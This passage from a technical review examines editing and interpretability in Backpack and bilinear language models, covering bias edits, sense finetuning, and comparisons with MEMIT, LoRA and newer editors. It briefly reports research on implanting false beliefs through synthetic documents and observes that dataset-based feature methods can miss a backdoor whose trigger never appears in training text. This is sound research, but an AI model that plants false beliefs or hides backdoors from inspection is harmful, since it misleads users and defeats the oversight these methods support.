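At similar levels of control, the Backpack's text is much closer to human writing. At its strongest setting, 35.3 percent of its texts are on topic, with a MAUVE score of 0.83. PPLM reaches 37.7 percent only at a setting with a score of 0.41. This may be because PPLM repeats the supplied words more often. At that setting, about one word in eight of its text comes from the list, compared with one in 29 for the Backpack (third column). Boosting a sense also promotes related words that the user did not list.

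PPLM might have done better in its usual configuration. Dathathri and colleagues chose each token from the ten most likely, and their method can also generate several candidates and discard repetitive ones. Hewitt and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary and varied only the step size.

Neither method is reliable, since most texts stay off topic even at the strongest settings. The classifier also accepts some texts that are repetitive or drift off topic. Hewitt and colleagues printed the first text it accepted for each topic. At strength 2, the Backpack's text about fashion starts with "This article is about the fashion label" and soon repeats *fashion* almost without interruption. Its text about food mentions food trucks and then describes a shooting. The PPLM samples have similar faults, including long runs of *pop* and *relationships*. The overall MAUVE score at strength 2 was still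 0.90, because a single score for all 17 topics can stay high even when one topic fails completely.

### Making *MacBook* evoke HP

The third edit replaces one association with another. Let $c$ be a sense vector of *MacBook*, and let $e_r$ and $e_a$ be the embeddings of *Apple*, the word to remove, and *HP*, the word to add. The edited vector is

$$\tilde c = c + \frac{c\cdot e_r}{\|e_r\|^2}\left(\frac{e_a}{\phi} - e_r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\|e_a\|^2}{\|e_r\|^2}$$

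(The paper prints the length of one of *Apple*'s sense vectors in the first denominator, but the projection it describes requires the length of *Apple*'s embedding.)

The fraction measures how strongly the sense favours *Apple*. The edit subtracts that much of *Apple*'s direction and adds a matching amount of *HP*'s, with $\phi$ correcting for the different lengths of the two embeddings. If the embeddings are at right angles, *HP* gains exactly the score that *Apple* loses. A sense that gave *Apple* a score of 6 and *HP* a score of 1 would give them 0 and 7 after the edit. A sense that gave *Apple* a score of zero would not change, so it is safe to apply the edit to all 16 senses of *MacBook*.

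In practice, embeddings of related words overlap. *Apple* and *HP* are both computer companies, so *Apple* probably keeps part of its score. The overlap also means the edit affects words it didn't target. If the embedding of *iPhone* is similar to that of *Apple*, *MacBook* will add less to the score of *iPhone* as well.

The evidence for this edit is a few samples. One continues a sentence about the MacBook with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". In another, after the same kind of edit for the quarterback Tom Brady, the model continues the prompt "I was thinking about Brady's role on" with the Colts instead of the Patriots, his team at the time. Hewitt and colleagues present these samples as a qualitative demonstration. They report no success rate and no test of whether the edit changed the model's other knowledge.

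Some limits of the edit follow from the mathematics, without such a test. The edit changes only what *MacBook* contributes to later words, so if a text mentions Apple and asks for its laptop, the senses of *Apple* still favour *MacBook*. The edit also swaps one associated word for another regardless of how each relates to *MacBook*. The same sense could contribute to the predictions after "The MacBook is made by" and "The MacBook competes with", and the swap would apply to both.

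### Interventions computed from bilinear weights

Pearce and colleagues tested whether a bilinear layer's eigenvectors matter by using them to fool their classifier of handwritten digits. They built an adversarial mask, a pattern of pixels that makes the classifier mistake other digits for a 3 when added to an image.

Adding the eigenvector for 3 itself would be imprecise, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. For each eigenvector, they therefore computed a mask that activates it without activating the other eigenvectors in a chosen set. In two dimensions, suppose the eigenvectors are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $v_1$ to an image would also activate $v_2$, because $v_1\cdot v_2 = 0.6$. The mask $m = (1, -0.75)$ avoids this:

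$$v_1\cdot m = 1, \qquad v_2\cdot m = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$$

The calculation uses only the weights, so it requires no training images and no runs of the model. The resulting mask lowered accuracy much more than a mask with the same pixels in random order, and the classifier labeled more images as 3s, even though the mask did not look like a 3. For a classifier that had overfitted, Pearce and colleagues could also build a mask that changed only pixels near the edge of the image.

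A second kind of intervention deletes eigenvectors instead of exploiting them. Keeping only a few per digit reduced accuracy by as little as 0.01 percent, so the deleted eigenvectors hardly matter for the task. But a bias edit should change a particular behaviour while preserving the others, and this deletion does not do that.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) came closer to testing a specific concept in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*. They trained agents to play simple video games with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. Their network scans the screen with small filters, and they replaced each filter's ReLU with a product of two filters. The bilinear agents matched and sometimes outperformed the ReLU agents on the easy levels of four games.

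In one game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell from the agent's internal activations whether there was cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. The probe was about 99 percent accurate on several layers. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so they also looked for the weights that produce the information. They computed the eigenvectors of the preceding bilinear layer for the probe's most important direction.

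Two filters work together. The positive one responds most strongly to the cheese but also to other patterns, and the negative one suppresses the other patterns without erasing the cheese. However, the analysed direction accounts for only 30 percent of the variation in the probe's weights, and covering 90 percent takes 16 directions.

They then deleted parts of the network to see which ones the agent needs. In the last hidden layer, many eigenvectors affect the choice of action, but keeping just one per action preserved a success rate near 100 percent. In the layers that scan the screen, keeping two eigenvectors per output was enough for full performance. This second result is guaranteed, because each of those outputs is a product of two linear maps and, like $x_1x_2$, has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, so keeping two eigenvectors removes nothing. Keeping only one per output is a more informative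 test, and the agent still solved the mazes but took wrong turns.

None of these deletions removes only the cheese filters. The most direct test of the concept would be to do that and check whether the mouse stops finding the cheese. Oozeer and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary. They add that the eigenvectors were hard to interpret without data, and that the inputs that activated them most strongly tended to be uninformative.

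No one appears to have removed a social bias from a bilinear or attention-only language model by editing its weights. Pearce and colleagues analysed the circuit for "not" in their small language model but did not change it.

Such an edit is possible in principle. In a bilinear layer, let $u$ be the unembedding of *she* minus that of *he*. Each eigenvector $v$ of the interaction matrix for $u$ adds $\lambda(v\cdot x)^2$ to the layer's direct effect on the gap between the two logits. Because the square is never negative, each term always favours the same pronoun, normalisation aside, much like a sense vector. One could cancel a term exactly by adding one hidden unit that computes $(v\cdot x)^2$ and multiplies it by $-\lambda u/\|u\|^2$. But this unit would also change the input to every later layer, and $v$ might respond to much more than one profession. A one-layer attention-only model would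 be easier to edit. It is already a Backpack, so one could change what each head writes when it attends to *nurse*.

### When an association is sometimes right

An edit that applies wherever a word occurs is useful if the association it changes is always unwanted. For example, nothing in "My CEO said that" justifies a strong preference for *he* as the next word.

The same edit does relatively little harm when the text states the person's gender. In the invented example of *The nurse said*, removing the sense lowered the probability of *she* from 88 to 50 percent. If an earlier mention of *mother* added 3 to the logit of *she* relative to *he*, the same edit would lower it only from 99 to 95 percent. This assumes that the weighting network gives *nurse* the same weight in both texts, which it may not.

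The edit is more harmful when the association is the correct answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected such cases in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, which has eight tests with 16,000 questions. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men but not women, and a synagogue may consider only Jewish candidates for an executive director who will plan its policies. Other questions are about which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. If sense 10 of *nurse* raises the score of *women* as well as *she*, removing it would make the model less accurate when it writes about who usually works as a nurse.

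Half of the questions require treating groups differently and half require treating them the same, so a model can't succeed by always doing one or the other. In tests on ten models, Wang and colleagues found that existing ways to reduce bias can backfire. For example, asking a model to correct its own bias can make it deny factual differences between groups. Nobody has tested an edited Backpack on these questions, and a model with 170 million parameters would probably do badly on them even before the edit.

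They also found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks give models higher scores for ignoring group differences. The bias ratio has the same property, since it reaches its ideal value when the model completely ignores the profession's association with gender. It would not measure any resulting loss of useful knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may contain information about relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Asking them first to identify the differences and then to decide whether they matter improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. If this explanation is right, deleting an association would be the wrong remedy, because models need it to identify the differences.

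The risk grows with the number of words an edit covers. In their search system, Afzali and colleagues halved the two most gendered senses of every word, not just of professions, so the edit also affected words like *mother* and *king*. They measured bias on 1,765 queries, after excluding those that contained explicitly gendered terms. Losing information about gender would matter most in the excluded queries, so the small drop in performance they report may not apply to them.

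Facts raise the same problem because many are true only for a time. Brady left the Patriots for the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020. Replacing the Patriots with the Buccaneers in the sense vectors for "Brady" would make text about 2021 more accurate but text about 2015 less so.

Someone could change a sense's weight only in certain contexts. The topic method does something similar by lowering its multipliers as the text develops. But the edit would need a rule for recognising those contexts. A simple rule would miss many cases, and a complex one might be as hard to inspect as the transformer that computes the weights.

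*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one targeted bias in a language model can make others worse. The Backpack's formula shows exactly how an edit changes every next-token logit, so it could help detect such effects, but the published bias evaluation covers only pronouns.

The most relevant measurements come from edits made by gradient descent rather than by hand. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, tested whether an edited model stayed consistent with a pronoun the text had already used for someone. In this and similar tests for other tasks, changes to sense vectors affected somewhat more cases than they should have, except under the strictest limit on how much the model's overall loss could rise.

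## Can an edit be learned from one example without damaging the rest of the model?

Editing a Backpack by hand means finding the right sense vector among 804,112 and deciding how to change it. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt and colleagues automated both steps. A user writes one simple sentence, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and an algorithm selects a few sense vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent. They tested the method on the 170-million-parameter Backpack.

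### One example, harder tests and a cap on damage

Such a sentence is called a canonical example. It consists of a prefix, one or two continuations, and a loss function for making a continuation more likely, making it less likely, or balancing two continuations. The model gets one example per behaviour but learns from 20 to 1,053 behaviours together, depending on the task. The test uses different and usually more complex text, such as a paragraph describing Mauritius that leads up to the name of its capital, so memorising the original sentence is not enough.

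The edited model must also stay close to the original on general web text:

$$\frac{\text{average loss after the edit}}{\text{average loss before the edit}} \le 1+\varepsilon$$

The three values of $\varepsilon$ cap the rise in loss at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent. Even the loosest cap is strict, letting the Backpack's perplexity rise only from 20.1 to about 20.16. Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small raised its loss by about 2 percent, more than 20 times what this cap allows.

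Even so, an average can hide concentrated damage. If all the damage fell on one token in 100,000, that token's probability could fall by a factor of 20 without exceeding the strictest cap. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the examples but where the edit should not apply.

| Task | Canonical example | Condition for success | Hard negatives |
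|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti" | At least 20% probability for the capital | Paragraphs about another city, such as Kyoto |
| Company heads | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | At least 5% for the name | CEOs of other companies |
| Stereotypes | "An attribute of researchers is coldhearted" (to be made less likely) | At most 0.1% for the stereotype | Dictionary definitions of the group |
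| Gender | "The nurse said", then *she* or *he* | Neither pronoun over 1.5 times as likely as the other | Texts that have already used a pronoun for the person |
| Temporal facts | A paragraph about someone or something newly important since 2019 | At least 5% for a name from its Wikipedia introduction | Older facts about other subjects |
| Hard syntax | "The pilots screen incoming flight data" | Correct verb form at least 16 times as likely as the wrong one | Ordinary sentences with the same nouns and verbs |

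The thresholds are low because natural text rarely has only one acceptable continuation. After a phrase like "its capital is", a model may reasonably assign substantial probability to *the* or *near*. But with a threshold, raising the probability of a capital from 1 to 19 percent counts as no improvement.

### Choosing about ten sense vectors

The method, called sense finetuning, first gives every sense vector $c$ a score:

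$$\text{importance}(c) = \sum_{t}\alpha_{tc} \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general text}}\Bigl[\sum_t \alpha_{tc}\Bigr]$$

Here $\alpha_{tc}$ is the contextualization weight of $c$ when the model predicts token $t$. The first sum covers the tokens of the continuations in the canonical example. The second term penalises senses that the model also uses in general text, and $\lambda$ was usually 1,000. To illustrate with invented numbers, a sense of *nurse* with a weight of 0.5 in the example and an average total of 0.0001 in general text would score 0.4. A sense of *the* with an average total of 2 in general text would score about −2,000, so the algorithm picks senses of the distinctive word.

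Sense finetuning selects the 5 to 12 highest-scoring sense vectors for each example and trains all the selected vectors together. The gender task has 20 professions and uses 8 senses for each, so the method changes at most 160 vectors, or 0.02 percent of the total.

Everything else stays frozen, including the transformer that computes the contextualization weights, so one can still calculate the edit's effect exactly, as with edits made by hand. Finetuning the whole model would remove this guarantee because it would change those weights too.

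The direction of the change follows from the Backpack's formula, in which a sense vector $c$ with weight $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\,(e_v\cdot c)$ to the logit of a token $v$ with embedding $e_v$. If the goal is to make token $y$ more likely, the loss is $-\log p(y) = -\ell_y + \log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_c = -\alpha\Bigl(e_y - \sum_v p(v)\,e_v\Bigr)$$

Gradient descent moves $c$ towards the embedding of the target word and away from the average embedding of the model's current predictions. The step is larger for a sense with more weight, and it shrinks as the prediction improves. The actual updates follow this direction only roughly, because the optimiser rescales them and a penalty discourages changes to predictions on general text.

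One of the canonical examples is "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The tokenizer splits both names, and the algorithm selected senses of *aur*, a fragment of *Nauru*. After training, these senses gave higher scores to *Y* and *aren*, the two pieces of *Yaren*.

For the gender task, the loss is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of *he* and *she*. The softmax denominators cancel, so the gradient is $\pm\alpha\,(e_{he}-e_{she})$. Training moves the senses of *nurse* towards *he* and away from *she* until the two words are equally likely. This is more precise than deleting sense 10 of *nurse* by hand, which also removes that sense's large contribution to *professional*. The trained edit affects *professional* only to the extent that the embedding of *professional* overlaps with $e_{he}-e_{she}$.

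### Results on the Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues compared sense finetuning with two standard methods on the same Backpack. Full finetuning updates all the parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to selected matrices. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Success before | Senses, 0.001% cap | Full, 0.001% cap | LoRA, 0.001% cap | Senses, 0.1% cap | Full, 0.1% cap | LoRA, 0.1% cap |
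|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9.2 | 12.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 13.9 | 5.2 | −0.9 |
| Hard syntax | 56.4 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Capitals | 9.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Company heads | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Temporal facts | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 29.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

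Under the strictest cap, sense finetuning raises success by 4.8 points on average, while full finetuning and LoRA barely change it. Under the 0.01 percent cap, sense finetuning raises success by 6.0 points, compared with 0.8 for full finetuning and 0.6 for LoRA.

Gender and syntax account for nearly four fifths of the 4.8 points, and the other four tasks gain only 1.6 on average. Gender and syntax both require the model to choose between two given words or forms, and a small change in the logits can decide that choice. On capitals, sense finetuning and full finetuning differ by 0.6 points. Full finetuning alone has a standard error of 0.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

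Success rates were also low before editing. On gender, the edit raises the rate from 9.2 to 21.2 percent, and the edited model still fails almost four tests in five. The tests use the same professions in new sentences, so they don't show whether an edit learned from *nurse* also works for *midwife*.

No method taught the models the temporal facts. This task has the longest examples, averaging 137 tokens, and the training paragraph may not contain the answer, which a few altered associations can't supply. In one test, the model has to give Phoebe Bridgers's birthplace after training on a general description of her as a singer-songwriter.

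The user writes only one example per behaviour, but choosing the method's settings takes more data. Hewitt and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for each method and task, and chose among them using a separate set of examples with hundreds of test texts. They found all the methods very sensitive to these settings.

### Damage that the cap misses

Hard negatives show side effects that barely change the average loss. Under the 0.1 percent cap, sense finetuning for stereotypes raised the loss on dictionary definitions from 51.9 to 59.1. The loss is summed over each definition, so an increase of 7.2 makes a definition about 1,300 times less likely. On ordinary sentences with the nouns and verbs from the syntax task, the loss rose by 5.4. Full finetuning raised neither loss by more than 0.1, and LoRA raised the loss by 2.1 on the definitions and 0.1 on the sentences.

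The formula explains this overgeneralisation. If an edit makes a sense of *researchers* lower the score of *coldhearted*, that sense will do so wherever the model gives it weight, and it will also lower the scores of words with similar embeddings. Under the 0.001 percent cap, the damage almost disappears (at most 0.1 on any task), but most of the benefit for stereotypes is lost too.

Pronouns are an encouraging exception. Under every cap, sense finetuning did not measurably reduce the model's ability to reuse a pronoun that the text had already used for someone. Hewitt and colleagues explain that the model can still copy the earlier pronoun. Copying uses the pronoun's own sense vectors, which the edit does not change.

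### Adding the edit to GPT-J

A Backpack with 170 million parameters is too weak for most uses, so Hewitt and colleagues transferred its edits to GPT-J-6B, an ordinary transformer about 35 times as large. They ran the two models side by side and added the change in the Backpack's logits to GPT-J's logits. If training changes each chosen sense $c$ by $\Delta_c$, then

$$\ell_y^{\text{new}} = \ell_y^{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,(e_y\cdot\Delta_c)$$

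where $\alpha_c$ is the total weight on that sense in the text. They set $\beta$ as close to 1 as the cap allowed. GPT-J's own parameters don't change, and the sum is zero for any text that contains none of the edited words. The models must share a tokenizer, as these two do. The extra computation is small because the edited and unedited Backpacks have the same contextualization weights, so the expensive part runs only once.

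The table gives the average change in success rate, starting from 40.2 percent.

| Cap on loss | GPT-J, full finetuning | GPT-J, LoRA | GPT-J plus the Backpack's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The combination does best only under the strictest cap. Under the 0.01 percent cap, LoRA does slightly better, and much better on company heads, where it gains 16.6 points to the combination's 1.0. Under the loosest cap, both ways of finetuning GPT-J itself do better than the combination.

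On gender, the gain under the strictest cap falls from 12.0 points in the Backpack to 4.7 in GPT-J. The correction was fitted to the Backpack's bias, and GPT-J's bias probably differs in size. For example, if the Backpack favours *she* after *nurse* by 1.5 logits and GPT-J favours it by 3, subtracting 1.5 logits still leaves GPT-J biased.

The GPT-J baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. They were tested with 10 trial settings instead of 25, and they used 16-bit numbers, while the Backpack used 32-bit ones. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. If the weights were stored at this precision, an update smaller than about 0.2 percent of a weight could be rounded away. The strictest cap requires tiny updates, so rounding might explain why full finetuning achieved nothing under that cap.

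### What an ordinary transformer can do

The main results compare ways to edit a Backpack. They don't show that a Backpack is easier to edit than a transformer of the same size, because Hewitt and colleagues did not compare the two under matched conditions. The closest evidence comes from their experiments on Pythia models, which are ordinary transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

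LoRA was the best of the finetuning methods there, but on gender it clearly weakened the models' ability to repeat the right pronoun. The comparison also included MEMIT, an editor designed for transformers. MEMIT looks for an internal vector at the last token of a chosen phrase that would make the model give the desired answer. It then changes the MLP matrices in several layers so that they produce this vector.

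MEMIT did poorly when it received only the prefix and the continuation, as the other methods did. It did much better when the researchers marked the words to edit, such as *nurse* in "The nurse said". These are the gains under the 0.01 percent cap:

| Task | MEMIT on Pythia-6.9B, unmarked | MEMIT on Pythia-6.9B, marked | Sense finetuning on the Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 | 4.3 |
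| Company heads | 1.7 | 21.8 | 0.6 |
| Gender | 7.3 | 32.2 | 11.7 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Hard syntax | 1.2 | −0.2 | 15.1 |

Pythia-6.9B is 40 times as large as the Backpack and starts from different success rates, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, the table weakens the claim that precise editing needs a special architecture. A person who writes a canonical example could easily mark one word. But sense finetuning finds that word automatically, and it also works on syntax and, to a lesser extent, stereotypes, where MEMIT fails even with the word marked.

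### Newer editors for ordinary models

Research since 2024 has made some older editors look worse and simple finetuning look better. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many earlier evaluations fed the model the correct answer word by word and cut off its output at the right length. When the model had to write its own answer, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5 percent of cases on average, compared with roughly 96 percent in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in sequence, success fell to about 10 percent. The canonical-example tests are less vulnerable to this problem because the probability of a full name is the chance that the model would write it, but they don't check what the model would write next.

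In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced finetuning's poor reputation to a mistake in how earlier researchers applied it. Those researchers had trained on each fact until the model learned it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Cycling through all the facts instead raised one LoRA variant's success rate from 3.8 to 90.5 percent. Hewitt and colleagues had already trained on all their examples together, so their baselines don't have this flaw.

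A second finding, more damaging to those baselines, is that Yang and colleagues got the best results by training just one layer, or one matrix within it. They dropped full finetuning because it harmed general abilities. Using the narrower training, they made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion parameters. It answered 99.8 percent of the edited questions correctly and 57.6 percent of reworded ones, while its average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 62.5. The 2024 comparison had no baseline that trained only one layer or matrix, and its LoRA runs covered between 10 and 90 percent of the layers.

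*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) limits damage to the rest of the model during editing. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters, the loss on general text rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. CrispEdit estimates $H$ from ordinary text and removes the high-curvature directions from every training step. The next table shows the results after 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B. The edited model wrote its own answers, with or without instructions that presented the prompt as a question. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

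| Method | Edits correct, with instructions | Edits correct, without | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| LoRA | 9.1% | 18.7% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| Single-layer finetuning | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

MEMIT works on Pythia, but evidently not for thousands of edits. Ikram and colleagues show that other methods can handle that many in an ordinary transformer. For facts, then, the Backpack's 2024 advantage over full finetuning and LoRA probably would not hold against current editors. However, none of these comparisons includes a Backpack, and benchmark scores are a much coarser measure of damage than a 0.001 percent cap on loss. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that its method preserves general language modelling better than its competitors, yet perplexity on WikiText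 rose from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Loss therefore rose about 1.1 percent, over ten times the loosest cap. Two other recent editors did far worse in tests for *ManiEdit* (2026), reducing a 7-billion-parameter model to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks within 100 edits.

A cap also protects only abilities that affect the loss on its reference text. In *Moir* (2026), models still solved 79.9 percent of GSM8K problems after 20,000 edits when the researchers used the models' own output to define what to preserve, but only 10.9 percent when they used Wikipedia. Hewitt and colleagues measured general loss on web pages, so a model could stay within their cap and still lose an ability that is rarely needed to predict web pages.

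Gender bias is a harder case for ordinary transformers. *LFTF* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the average probability gap between *he* and *she* after profession words. Four model editors, including MEMIT, overcorrected badly. After "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave *she* 53 percent and *he* 2 percent, while an edited model gave *he* 100 percent. MEMIT had done well on the Pythia gender task because Hewitt and colleagues changed its goal to balancing the pronouns.

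Qin and colleagues had more success when they finetuned only the last block of Qwen2.5-7B. On their shortest prompts, the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.10, and the model became better at following explicit hints about a person's gender. But its GSM8K score dropped from 50.2 to 36.9 percent, and the same method made Llama-3-8B worse at following the hints. Finetuning all of Qwen2.5-7B removed nearly all the bias, but the model then ignored the hints almost completely. The Backpack's pronoun edit had no such side effect in its hard negatives, although a model that small can't be meaningfully tested on mathematics.

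### Sparse edits without a Backpack

Sense finetuning changes a few parameters that the model uses for the example but rarely for other text. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP layer with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model a fact, they updated the 500 slots that it used much more for that fact than for general text.

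After the model learned 1,000 facts, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11 percent. For a standard model of the same base size, the drop was 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full finetuning. These results suggest that much of the benefit of sense finetuning comes from its sparsity, which doesn't require log-linear outputs. But a memory slot affects the prediction only through later layers, so no simple formula gives the effect of changing it. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to add memory slots to existing transformers.

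Cruz and Aji added sense vectors beside a frozen transformer. They strengthened one sense of a word by 20 percent to make suitable synonyms more likely, and compared this with changing one coordinate of the transformer's internal vector. The coordinate edit had 6.2 times as much effect on the synonyms but changed the overall predictions 31 times as much, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. They conclude that senses steer more precisely. But for changes this small, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Shrinking the coordinate edit until it affected the synonyms as much as the sense edit did would divide its KL divergence by about 39, making it slightly smaller than the sense edit's.

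### Associations and beliefs

Continuing a sentence correctly is also a modest goal for an edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a 70-billion-parameter model would act on an implanted falsehood, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven, estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, and defend its answer in a debate. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that changes selected weights directly, mostly failed these tests. Finetuning on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single claim often succeeded, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

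Hewitt and colleagues did not test consequences like these. Sense finetuning makes *Yaren* more likely after *Nauru*, but it does not change the transformer that computes the contextualization weights, so the edit gives that transformer no information about the capital to use in later reasoning.

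## What remains unexplained after the output has been decomposed?

A Backpack's decomposition shows which sense vectors contributed to a prediction and how much each one added. It doesn't explain why the transformer inside the Backpack assigned those weights to the senses, and an important part of the computation may have happened in that transformer.

### When the wrong word seems responsible

*Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs* (Chen and Kim, 2023) looks at these weights directly. It studies how the 170-million-parameter Backpack chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "the author laughs and smiles" and "the authors laugh and smile". The paper is coursework for a Stanford class on language processing, with Hewitt as mentor, and some of its tests use only 20 sentences.

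The second verb depends on whether the subject is *author* or *authors*. In the decomposition, however, sense 5 of *the* contributes most to the choice, and its vector is the same in both sentences. This sense gives very low scores to plural verb forms such as *were*, *have* and *remain*, so it favours singular verbs. The transformer apparently signals a plural subject by giving this sense less weight.

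As an invented example, suppose the sense scores *smiles* 8 points higher than *smile*, and everything else in the sum favours *smile* by 2. With a weight of 0.5, the sense adds 4 points in favour of *smiles*, which ends up 2 ahead. If the weight drops to 0.1 and every sense vector stays the same, the sense adds only 0.8 and *smile* ends up 1.2 ahead.

Chen and Kim tested the role of the weights by running singular sentences with the weights from their plural counterparts, and vice versa. The table shows how many sentences the model got right with the original weights but wrong after the swap.

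| Type of sentence | Singular sentence, plural weights | Plural sentence, singular weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two verbs joined by *and* | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| One verb after the subject | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Reflexive pronoun | 14 of 140 | 1 of 140 |
| Verb in a subordinate clause | 31 of 240 | 4 of 240 |

In the sentences with two verbs, the weights alone could override the subject. They rarely did so in the longer constructions, so the subject's senses must still matter there. The model tends to give plural verbs higher probability, which may partly explain why plural weights had more effect.

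Multiplying sense 5 of *the* by different amounts changed the verbs in the predicted direction, so the decomposition was useful for controlling the output. However, Chen and Kim point out that a word's contribution to the sum doesn't measure how responsible the word is for the prediction. Measuring that would require analyzing the transformer. Reading the raw weights isn't enough, because even small differences between them can affect the prediction in ways that are hard to see.

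Gender could also affect the output through the weights. If the transformer weights the senses of *said* differently after *nurse* than after *CEO*, some of the stereotype will survive any edit to the senses of *nurse*. This might explain part of the bias that remained after Hewitt and colleagues removed sense 10. Swapping the weights between "My nurse said that" and "My CEO said that" would be a simple test.

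### What a list of top words leaves out

The sense vectors are also harder to interpret than a list of their highest-scoring words suggests. For sense 5 of *the*, the lowest-scoring words are the informative ones. When Chen and Kim plotted the scores for the entire vocabulary, content words such as *sports* had roughly bell-shaped distributions. Several senses of function words such as *and* had lopsided distributions or more than one peak, with groups such as plural nouns concentrated in one area. Chen and Kim suspect these areas correspond to grammatical categories, which a list of ten words would not show.

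Word fragments are another problem. Sense 9 of *science* favours *religion*, but also *rology*, *hydra* and *nec*. Fragments also have their own sense vectors, which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge are hard to interpret when the fragment doesn't point to a single word. For example, the edit that added the capital of Nauru to the model changed senses of *aur*, which can also occur in unrelated names.

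Hewitt and colleagues don't consider any architecture inherently interpretable, but argue that each offers tools that suit some purposes and not others. A Backpack offers a guarantee about how its sense vectors affect predictions, and the usefulness of that guarantee depends on whether the senses have specialised in a way that suits the task. This is a reasonable defence of Backpacks as models that people can edit. But the guarantee applies only once the weights are known, and in the example of *author* and *authors* the cause lies in how the transformer sets those weights.

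### One sum, two decompositions

A decomposition can be exact and still have parts that mean nothing to a person, even when no hidden network is involved. Suppose *nurse* has two senses that always receive equal weights, and consider two versions of the model:

| Version | Sense | Score for *she* | Score for *professional* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Separated | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 1 |
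| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The scores add up to 4 for *she* and 6 for *professional* in both versions, so the two models make identical predictions in every text. The predictions therefore give no reason to prefer the separated version, although it is easier to understand. Deleting sense 1 in that version removes only the gender association, whereas deleting either sense in the mixed version changes both associations.

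A real Backpack has less freedom than this because its sense weights vary from text to text. If a text gives sense 1 a weight of 0.5 and sense 2 a weight of 0.1, the separated version adds 2 to the logit of *she* and the mixed version adds 1.6. Training can then favor one version over the other, but only weakly for senses that the model nearly always uses together.

Eigenvectors provide a natural way to split a bilinear layer, but in deep models Pearce and colleagues need SAEs to choose the output directions, so their analysis still depends on data. They read weights partly because methods based on a dataset may fail on inputs unlike it. The coefficients for a chosen direction are exact for every input, but the SAE only supplies directions that help reconstruct activations on its training text. If that text never contains the trigger for a backdoor, the SAE will probably have no feature for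 it, and nobody will think to compute the interaction matrix that would expose it.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

If the same model has many exact decompositions, researchers need a way to choose between them. Gauderis and colleagues propose description length, the number of bits it takes to write an explanation down. They adapt a principle from statistics called minimum description length, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data once the model is known. Here the network's behaviour takes the place of the data:

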